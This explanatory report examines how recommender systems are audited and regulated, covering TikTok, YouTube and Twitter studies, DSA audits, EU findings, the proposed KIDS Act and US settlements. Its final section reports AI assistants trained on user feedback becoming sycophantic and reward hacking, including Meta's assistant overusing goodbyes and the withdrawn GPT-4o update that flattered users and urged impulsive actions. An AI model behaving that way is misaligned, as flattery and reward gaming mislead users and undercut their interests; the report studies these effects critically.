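| Test accounts | What the system recommends to an account of known age and behaviour | Researchers script the behaviour |
| Donated data | What real people saw over a long period | No comparison with the feed they would otherwise have had |
| Browser extension | What real users see, and how a control changes it if users are randomly assigned | Volunteers on desktop computers |
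| Survey of real feeds | How people judge the posts they were given | Few posts per person |
| Article 37 audit | Whether a company's rules and procedures exist and operate | Auditors mostly check procedures, not results |

### Test accounts on TikTok

Researchers register test accounts, or sock puppets, for invented users, decide how each will react to videos, and record what the platform recommends next. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes accounts that connected through residential internet addresses in the United States, with matching language and time-zone settings. A language model used each video's description and transcript to predict how a user with a given interest and stance would react. The team also tested the set-up against existing bot detectors, because platforms ban accounts they recognize as automated.

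The advantage of this method is that researchers know everything an account has done. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok still gave "You commented on similar videos" as an explanation for 34% of the videos it showed them.

Researchers can also test whether a limit for teenagers has any effect by varying only an account's stated age. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) collected over 7,000 videos, classified them as harmful or not, and ran adult and youth accounts that either watched passively or engaged actively. Their preliminary results show minimal differences between what the two age groups saw. This suggests that TikTok's age-based limits may have little effect, but it does not show whether both groups saw many harmful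 videos or few.

A large number of videos can also give false confidence in such a result. Videos from one account resemble each other because the account's early reactions shape what it sees later. Suppose an audit runs five adult and five youth accounts that each see 700 videos, and the correlation between videos from the same account is 0.05. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 699 × 0.05, or about 36, so the 7,000 videos carry only as much information as about 195 independent ones. If 10% of the adult accounts' videos were harmful and a limit halved that share for the youth accounts, the audit would miss the difference about three times in four. Adding accounts would help far more than collecting more videos from each one.

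*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) concludes that earlier audits reproduce poorly and remain valid only for a short time. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok's explanations for its recommendations had disappeared from the app by the time they wrote their paper.

### Hostile posts on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined the real feeds of 806 American adults recruited in February 2023. A Chrome extension collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed and hid the page while it did so. At the same time, the team fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed.

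Participants then answered questions about each of these posts, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. For each post, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. They also rated the partisanship and hostility of political posts. The table shows the difference between the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

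| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

If ratings were normally distributed with the same spread in both feeds, a randomly chosen political post from the engagement-ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time. A difference of 0.24 standard deviations would correspond to 57%. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

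The study cannot separate the effect of the engagement terms from the effect of any limits, and neither can the companies' own experiments with chronological feeds. If Twitter's penalty on predicted reports was already in force in February, it did not stop the feed from amplifying hostile posts.

The team then simulated a feed that ranked posts by stated preference. Each post scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The new feed kept the ten highest-scoring of roughly twenty posts, breaking ties at random. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

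In a simulation, researchers ranked posts by preference and broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side. Such hostility fell sharply, and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. This strict priority ordering has an effect because preference scores with only three possible values often tie. The simulation had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get a different result.

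Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated the posts immediately, so the study does not show whether any change in their views of the other side lasted. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility. Piccardi and colleagues later detected a significant effect on X after a week of strong demotion.

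### YouTube's buttons

An extension can also test a control by experiment. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) did this for the Mozilla Foundation with 22,722 volunteers, using an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla, people who opted in were randomly assigned to one of five groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth, it did nothing. Unlike the TikTok users in New York's lawsuit, Mozilla's volunteers had agreed to take part in an experiment.

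Researchers studying YouTube's feedback controls collected about 568 million recommendations from volunteers' browsers and reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the history prevented 29%, "dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" prevented 11%.

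*The 'You' in YouTube matters very little* reports YouTube's objection that the method did not account for how its controls actually work. The objection has some force, because if YouTube intends "not interested" to remove one video and not its whole subject, the button may work as intended while similar videos keep coming. But it still fails users who press it to avoid the subject. The results describe YouTube as it was in 2022, four years ago, but the random assignment still makes the study a good model for testing user controls.

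### Do test accounts behave like people?

Platforms usually answer unfavourable audits by saying that test accounts do not behave like people, and many researchers partly agree. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes simulated behaviour as "often very artificial and unrealistic". *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, used new accounts with one interest each, in one location, and collected most of its data over ten days. Real teenagers have several interests and long account histories. An account that reacts only to diet videos will probably receive more of them than a typical teenager does.

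Because of this objection, test accounts can't be used to estimate how much harmful content typical users see. The objection matters much less when researchers compare two accounts that behave identically and differ only in age. A limit meant to protect every teenage account should also protect one that behaves oddly. Dispersion in particular is meant for accounts with very narrow interests. Real users' feeds can also become that narrow, as happened to the 16-year-old in TikTok's control group, who didn't have the safeguard.

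Studies of real users avoid the objection but have other gaps. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real TikTok data which found that the platform personalized 30% to 50% of what people saw, and that likes and follows had the most influence. An audit using test accounts that never like or follow anything could therefore underestimate how much a feed narrows. But records of what people saw do not show what they would have seen without a limit. Milli and colleagues accepted only adults who used Chrome, so their design cannot show what a 14-year-old sees on a phone. Researchers could combine the methods by replaying a consenting teenager's recorded likes and pauses on two new accounts, one registered as 14 and the other as 25.

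### What Article 37 auditors checked

Article 37 auditors can demand access to a platform's systems, test environments, staff and personal data, as DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* explains, so they do not need to imitate users. Only the European Commission has comparable access. Meta (2024) said that a team of more than 40 people spent over 20,000 hours supporting its first audit.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. According to Solarova and colleagues, auditors in that round followed an assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents and settings, watched procedures, interviewed managers, sought confirmation from third parties and repeated some procedures themselves. These techniques suit a system that stays the same after the auditor leaves, but recommenders keep changing. YouTube's ACT, for example, can recompute its guardrail weights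 every day.

The table shows how auditors tested one duty, which is to let users choose between a platform's recommender options.

| Platform, year and auditor | What the auditor examined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2024, EY | Recommendations before and after changing an option | Passed, with no figure for the size of the change |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2024, EY | Whether users could easily find and change the option | Passed |
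| TikTok, 2024, KPMG | Whether the options altered recommendations throughout the period | Failed for lack of evidence |
| X, 2025, BDO | Public documentation and the "For You" and "Following" tabs | Passed |

KPMG failed TikTok in its audit because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender during the year. The other auditors reported no such problem, although their platforms' recommenders also keep changing. A platform can therefore get a worse audit result because its auditor asked a harder question.

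The tests for minors were similarly uneven. EY said it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguishes minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure. For Meta, EY accepted a user's stated age as enough for reasonable certainty, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult.

In the later audit that X (2025) published, BDO drew conclusions on 75 requirements for the period from August 2024 to June 2025. X passed 51 of them, some with comments. For 14 others, the relevant situation had not arisen, so BDO assessed only the design of X's procedures. Although the report is long, its listed tests on the safety of minors cover only the removal of users under 13 and restrictions on advertising, not the posts that X recommends to teenagers.

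BDO did not test the remaining ten requirements because the Commission was investigating X over them. These include the duties in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are the most relevant to harmful recommendations. BDO argued that it lacked documents explaining the basis of the investigation. But X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had issued negative opinions on the same duties while the Commission was investigating, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), so an open investigation does not prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion. X then replaced FTI with BDO. The negative opinions may not have been the reason, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can drop one that criticizes it.

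### Grades without numbers

The overall grades give little information because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Compact (2026), a journal article by KPMG staff, reports that in the second round 19 platforms received a negative opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. Yet KPMG (2026) found that only 6% of individual conclusions were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. If a platform faced 75 requirements and had an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would avoid a negative opinion only about 1% of the time.

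Google (2025) complained that all of its audited services, including YouTube, received a negative opinion even though, by its count, it had complied with 94% of the audited obligations. It added that a failure may concern only documentation or an isolated event. That is a fair criticism of the overall grade, but the 94% figure is not much more informative, because it gives publishing a contact address for authorities the same weight as protecting minors.

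None of the checks in the table above compared harmful recommendations with a numerical limit. BDO said it applied no materiality threshold, the level of error that separates a pass from a failure, when it tested X's recommender options and protections for minors. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) criticizes auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those from recommenders.

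The third round is still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, find that most companies now compare their child-protection processes with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors a common standard, but only for processes. Some auditors challenge a company's reasoning. FTI failed Pornhub on the protection of minors for the second year in a row and rejected its arguments against site-wide age checks. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear what share of all AI-generated videos this was.

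Auditors have the access they would need to check whether a platform keeps to a numerical limit. Suppose a platform promised that teenagers would never see more than one dieting video in any ten consecutive recommendations. An auditor could draw one stored feed from each of 3,000 randomly chosen teenage users, spread over the whole year, and count the feeds that broke the rule. If none did, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of feeds broke it. Sampling across the year would also largely solve the problem KPMG met at TikTok, since it would test the recommender's output after each change without requiring the auditor to understand the change. The platform would first have to publish the limit and a definition of a dieting video, and the auditor would have to check a sample of the labels, because a classifier that missed most dieting videos would make the platform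 look compliant.

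## What regulators and courts have found and ordered

Auditors have no numerical limit to test against, partly because the law doesn't set one. Instead, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to minors and to mental wellbeing. The assessment has to cover how the design of a recommender system influences each risk (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 35 requires these platforms to reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Article 28 also requires all but the smallest platforms to protect minors.

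Article 35 sets neither a ceiling ε on harm nor a weight λ for trading harm against engagement. "Effective" means that harm has to fall, and "proportionate" means that the burden of reducing it also matters. In the six-item example, moving from list ABC to ABD loses about 11 minutes of engagement per harmful view avoided, and moving from BDE to DEF loses 200. A regulator could easily argue that a company should make the first change and need not make the second, but Article 35 sets no stopping point between them.

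The European Commission enforces these duties against the largest platforms. It first issues preliminary findings, and the company can examine the evidence and reply in writing. The Commission also consults a board of national regulators. It can then issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. According to EUbusiness, the fine must reflect the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach.

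A fine works more like a penalty term than a constraint, because a company can decide to pay it. Suppose a platform earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, and a safer feed would cut that EU turnover by 5%. The safer feed would then cost 1% of worldwide turnover a year, so the maximum DSA fine, 6% of worldwide annual turnover, would equal six years of that loss. If the company sees only a 25% chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine equals a year and a half of the loss. The DSA also allows regulators to impose daily payments while a breach continues, which makes it harder to treat a fine as a one-off expense.

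### TikTok's design and its young users

In February 2026, the European Commission issued its first findings on harm to TikTok's users, which concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A company that tracked these figures as guardrails would at least notice when a new ranking model increased night-time use.

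The Commission also found TikTok's existing remedies weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. In TikTok's own test, a 60-minute prompt cut average use by about a minute and a half a day, which supports the first criticism. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to The Journal's *EU tells TikTok it needs to change 'addictive' design*.

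In July, the European Commission added preliminary findings on minors' accounts. It wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users in the "For You" feed. This would be an eligibility filter based on the author's age, and it would protect the minors who post videos rather than the people who watch them.

### The rabbit-hole findings

The findings of 6 November 2026 deal with ranking itself. TikTok's system treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Commission officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender.

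Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and examined some 20,000 videos, with advice from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in how such systems are designed. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". The officials argued that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage when a person sees hundreds or thousands of them, a kind of harm that prevalence figures miss.

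The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many accounts or users the 20,000 videos came from, and videos from a handful of accounts would be much weaker evidence than the same number from thousands. The clinicians' judgement can support the claim that long runs of such videos endanger some people, but because it isn't experimental evidence, it can't support an estimate of how many people are endangered or how seriously.

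The Commission concluded that TikTok had neither assessed this risk adequately nor reduced it effectively. Martin reports its view of three safeguards:

- Dispersion, which is supposed to diversify the feed, is ineffective.
- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
- Tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

TikTok's published risk assessment gives outsiders little basis for disputing this. Isola finds that the 2025 report describes the purpose of dispersion but not how much repetition it allows, beyond a statement that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". That description would fit a limit of one video in three as well as one in twenty.

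The report also rates the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. It bases the lower rating partly on the removal of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion acts on videos that TikTok leaves up, so removals are not evidence of whether it works. TikTok's backtest on American users measured something more relevant, but the review that describes it is under court seal.

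TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), and said it gives users direct control over what they see. All three sets of findings were still preliminary in early November, and the Commission had not fined TikTok over any of them. It had closed only the part of the case on advertising transparency, where TikTok made binding commitments in December 2025.

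### What it means to put stated preferences first

In a press release quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission suggested changes such as relying more on users' explicit preferences, disabling viewing time as an indicator, making controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. Relying more on preferences changes the objective, while disabling viewing time removes a signal, and the two can have quite different effects.

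Suppose a user has tapped "not interested" on diet videos but still tends to watch them to the end. The system scores each video as

score = 0.1 × predicted seconds watched + w × s

where s is −1 for themes the user has rejected and 0 for everything else. A cookery video with 20 predicted seconds competes with a diet video.

| Rule | Diet video | Score of diet video | Score of cookery video | Shown first |
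|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 60 seconds | 4 | 2 | Diet |
| w = 5 | 60 seconds | 1 | 2 | Cookery |
| w = 5 | 80 seconds | 3 | 2 | Diet |
| w = 2, viewing time removed | 60 or 80 seconds | −2 | 0 | Cookery |

Giving more weight to the user's choice helps only until a diet video is gripping enough to outweigh it. If viewing time no longer counts, any positive weight on the user's choice is enough.

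Few users touch ranking controls, so without viewing time, s would be 0 for every video for nearly everyone, and the system would have to order their feeds by something else. If it used likes, a person who likes diet videos would still get more of them. Likes and follows appear to influence TikTok's recommendations the most, so disabling viewing time alone might change less than the Commission hopes. Stated preferences also don't help someone who sincerely asks for more sad videos while depressed.

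The Commission had already favoured explicit preferences in its non-binding July 2025 guidelines on what Article 28 requires for minors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute described the guidelines as the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit input, such as chosen preferences, feedback and survey answers. A like is hard to classify, because people use it both to react to a video and to ask for similar ones.

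### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation, the EU KIDS Act, that would turn some of these recommendations into binding rules. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes law. According to Martin, it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said their TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

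Article 10 of the proposal is stricter, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. For minors, a recommender would have to give "priority and primary weight" to preferences the user has stated. Recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals would be off by default. The system could not use personal data from outside the service or expose minors to suggested content that puts their safety at risk, including through repetition. Platforms would also have to evaluate their recommenders with measures of quality, safety and mental health.

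"Primary weight" is hard to define mathematically. In the formula above with w = 5, the weight on stated preference is 50 times the weight on a second of viewing. If viewing is measured in minutes instead, its weight becomes 6, which is larger than the weight on stated preference, although the ranking is identical. "Priority" could mean a strict ordering in which engagement only breaks ties, but most videos would tie for a user who has stated no preferences. A regulator could avoid both problems by testing the result, such as by measuring how many diet videos a teenager sees in the month after rejecting them.

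The rule that turns implicit signals off by default is easier to check and probably matters more. If teenagers could turn the signals back on, some would, but Meta's experience with hidden like counts suggests that many people keep the default.

Article 9 covers features outside ranking. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, it would bar platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks and rewards for posting. Children aged 13 and 14 could use social media only through accounts that a parent sets up, for at most an hour a day. The design rules would apply to every user unless the platform had established that they were over 18, so an adult who declined an age check would also get the restricted feed.

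A separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, also covers addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions.

### Settlements in the United States

American cases have so far produced firmer limits on users' time than on ranking. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. In August, Meta settled with 29 states over claims that it had addicted and harmed children. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, puts the payment at up to $17.1 billion, while Holt (2026), in *Meta Will Pay Up To $18 Billion To Settle States' Lawsuit*, puts it at up to $18 billion.

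TikTok settled with Alabama in September, days before a trial. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the state could receive up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach similar agreements. The table compares the main terms for teenagers. The Meta terms come from *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* by Stonelake (2026), a former Meta director who has sued the company.

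| Kind of term | Meta | TikTok in Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Option of a chronological, non-personalized feed | Option of a non-personalized feed |
| Daily time | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram by default | Two hours |
| Night | Most use blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | No use from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Pauses | Increasingly prominent during long sessions | After 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use |
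| Other design | Like counts hidden, most notifications muted in school hours, optional limits on autoplay | Accounts private by default |

These terms don't require either company to change the formula behind its personalized feed. Teenagers have to choose the alternative feed, and past evidence suggests few will. Those who do will still see posts from accounts they follow, so someone who follows twenty dieting accounts could get a feed full of dieting posts. The alternative may also lose useful limits on low-quality posts, as Facebook's chronological feed probably did in the 2020 experiments. Commission officials said the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

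The time limits reduce harm without changing what the feed contains. Suppose a teenager watches three videos a minute for three hours a day, and a tenth of them are about dieting. A two-hour limit cuts the number of dieting videos from 54 to 36 a day, but they still make up a tenth of the feed. If harm grows with the square of the number watched, it falls by 56%. The limit does nothing for a teenager who watches for 90 minutes. A teenager covered by both settlements could still spend two hours on TikTok and another two on Meta's apps.

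A time budget can also reduce the viewing a company loses to a harm limit. Suppose that spacing out diet videos would cut the first teenager's watching from 180 minutes a day to 150. If a time limit already holds the teenager to 120 minutes, spacing out the videos doesn't reduce viewing any further. The company therefore has less reason to resist a limit on ranking for its heaviest users once a time limit is in force.

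Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Its settlement took effect as a court judgment on 27 August, and an independent auditor will produce five annual reports on compliance. Meta must introduce the chronological option within four months and the two-hour limit within six. The time and night limits last five years, and other measures last ten. Stonelake points out that messaging doesn't count towards the time limits and that parents can override several of the protections.

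### Two British codes for children

The UK's rules are closer to the filters and demotions that platforms already use. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued its Protection of Children Codes under the Online Safety Act 2023, and they took effect in July 2025. Under the codes, services whose recommenders pose a medium or high risk to children must exclude from children's recommended feeds any content likely to be pornographic or to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also make other harmful material, such as bullying and violent content, less prominent. A service can follow the codes or meet its legal duties in another way. If it does neither, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

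The codes specify which harms to filter and which to demote, but they don't set a classifier threshold or the size of the demotion. In the earlier example of 100,000 candidate videos, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 missed 230 of the 1,000 harmful ones, and a filter with a threshold of 0.2 missed 90. A platform using either filter could claim to bar content that is "likely" to be harmful, if the word covers a 20% chance.

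The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has a separate Children's Code, in full force since September 2021. It requires services to turn profiling off by default for children unless they can show a compelling reason not to. A service that profiles children has to protect them from harmful effects, such as being fed content that damages their health. Under a strict reading, services would have to remove most personal engagement signals from children's feeds by default, as they would under the KIDS Act. But the exception leaves room for a platform to argue that personalization is the service its users came for.

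Britain has since gone further. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* lists a UK social media ban for under-16s among the precedents for the EU proposal.

### The demands as an optimization problem

Most of these demands correspond to a specific change in how a platform builds its feed or how long people can use it.

| Demand | Where it appears | Type of limit | Number in the rule |
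|---|---|---|---|
| Give more weight to stated preferences | November findings, KIDS Act | Changed objective | None |
| Stop using viewing time or other implicit signals | November findings, KIDS Act | Removed signal | None needed |
| Reduce harmful repetition | Article 35, KIDS Act | Cap on cumulative exposure | None |
| Keep the most harmful content out of children's feeds | Ofcom's codes | Eligibility filter | No classifier threshold |
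| Make other harmful content less prominent | Ofcom's codes | Demotion | No minimum size |
| Offer a non-personalized feed | Both settlements | Changed objective, if the user chooses it | None needed |
| Limit daily use | Both settlements, KIDS Act | Time budget | Two hours, or one hour at ages 13 and 14 |
| Stop night-time use | Both settlements | Time budget of zero | Midnight to 6 a.m. |

All the numbers concern time. A platform can count minutes exactly without deciding what a video is about, whereas a cap on harmful repetition needs a definition of the theme, a classifier to detect it and a period over which to count.

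### Should the law set a number for exposure?

The main argument for a numerical limit is that without one, the company sets its own and can change it unnoticed, as TikTok can with its adjustable "risk tolerance". A published number would give auditors something to test and let parents compare platforms. It could also speed up enforcement. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in 2024 and had not reached a final decision on rabbit holes by early November 2026. *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don'ts list, EU official says* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes the hope that specific rules in general would speed up enforcement. Companies would benefit too. The law firm Slaughter and May asks how platforms can comply with the DSA while still trying to attract and engage users, and what the Commission must prove before it forces a redesign.

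A numeric cap would also have drawbacks. People tolerate different amounts of repetition, so one cap would be too strict for some and too loose for others. A company would have little reason to go below the cap, and an automatic tuner like ACT would relax the penalty as soon as the feed complied. Creators could relabel diet videos as "wellness" to avoid being counted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Youth Personalization Report* (2026) concludes that no single measure addresses all the risks of personalization and that each involves tradeoffs, which is a reason not to rely on one fixed rule.

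The objection about differences between people applies equally to time limits. Both settlements adopt a two-hour limit, although two hours is not a natural boundary between safe and harmful use, because a rough limit that everyone can check may protect more people than a precise limit that is impossible to verify.

Free expression is a harder problem. The Commission stresses that its case is not about removing content, but under a legal cap on videos about sadness, the state would still decide which lawful subjects people see less often. The cap could also limit videos in which people describe their recovery from depression, since a classifier may not distinguish these from videos that make depression worse. Removing viewing time from the ranking avoids this, because the same rule applies whatever the subject of the video. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, observes that the proposal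 almost exclusively regulates the design of services, which also lets the EU legislate in a field where member states have traditionally judged content.

American law makes the distinction more important. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, but the Court left open whether this covers feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A rule against engagement signals is therefore more likely to survive than a cap on a subject, though platforms contest even rules against engagement signals. In August 2026, Meta and other companies asked a court to block a California law that bars platforms from algorithmically recommending posts to minors without parental consent. MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026) quotes Meta's claim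 that it would have to "fundamentally transform its services". A settlement avoids the constitutional question, since a company can agree to limits that a legislature might not be able to impose. Stonelake doubts that Meta's terms would survive review if a law mandated them broadly.

Another objection concerns age checks. Joe Mullin argues in Techdirt that legal risk from an American package of bills, also called the KIDS Act, will push companies to check everyone's age, reducing people's privacy and their ability to use the internet without revealing sensitive data. The EU proposal is open to the same criticism, because its protections apply until a platform has established that a user is an adult.

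A regulator could get much of the benefit of a numerical limit on repetition without setting the number itself. It could require each platform to publish its own limit, the themes the limit covers, and how much of that content its most exposed users see, and then judge under Article 35 whether the limit is strict enough. The platform would still make the first decision about which lawful themes to space out, as TikTok already does. The limit would be public, but the Commission could keep its test accounts secret. This would not settle how much repetition is too much, and a company might publish a lax limit, but outsiders could check the figure in dispute.

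## What training on user feedback does to AI assistants

The European Commission wants TikTok to rely less on viewing time and more on users' explicit preferences. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, which write answers instead of selecting existing posts, already get a lot of explicit feedback. People give an answer a thumbs-up or a heart, or choose between two versions. Training on this feedback can make an assistant more popular, but it can also increase sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

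### How feedback reaches an assistant

The process usually has four steps:

1. The company records how users react to answers. Besides ratings, it can record whether a person continues the conversation, asks for a different answer or comes back the next day.
2. It trains a reward model on these records. Given a conversation and a possible answer, the reward model predicts, for example, the probability of a thumbs-up.
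3. The assistant writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The company compares users' ratings and usage of the new and old versions in a live test.

Companies often combine separate rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval in a weighted sum, much like a recommender's value function. But a recommender can show an overrated item only if someone has already made it, whereas an assistant in training can come up with new answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

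### Returning users at Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early live test on Chai, an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The system left the chatbot itself unchanged. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and a reward model picked one to show.

The team tested three reward models over 30 days and compared each with using no reward model. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

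| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have stayed, a 30% increase means 13% did. The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The study measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, none of which would show whether the extra use was good for people.

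### Love reactions at Meta

Meta went further and trained the assistant itself on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart ("love") reaction that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. They trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and combined it with two reward models based on expert ratings, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

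The team weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tried three weights for love. It then tested each of the three versions on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on love | Replies that received a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | none (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

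People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern, and training against it led the assistant to overuse goodbyes. With a weight of 0.3, it sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user showed no sign of wanting to stop. For each extra heart, it produced about 74 extra replies containing "bye". Both versions trained on love also asked about half as many follow-up questions and took on a more cheerful tone.

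Han and colleagues write that training on "love" reactions, the hearts users give to responses, maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in their own offline tests. The love reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely give them hearts.

The 28% gain is statistically strong, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and should probably be wider because prompts from the same person, like videos from one test account, are not independent.

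The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But the 28% gain raised the share of hearts by only 0.028 percentage points, so even if hearts caused people to return, the odds would rise by only about 0.02%.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

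The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward. If one new reward favours the flattering answer by 0.12 and another by 0.10, the honest answer still scores higher when either is added alone, but lower when both are.

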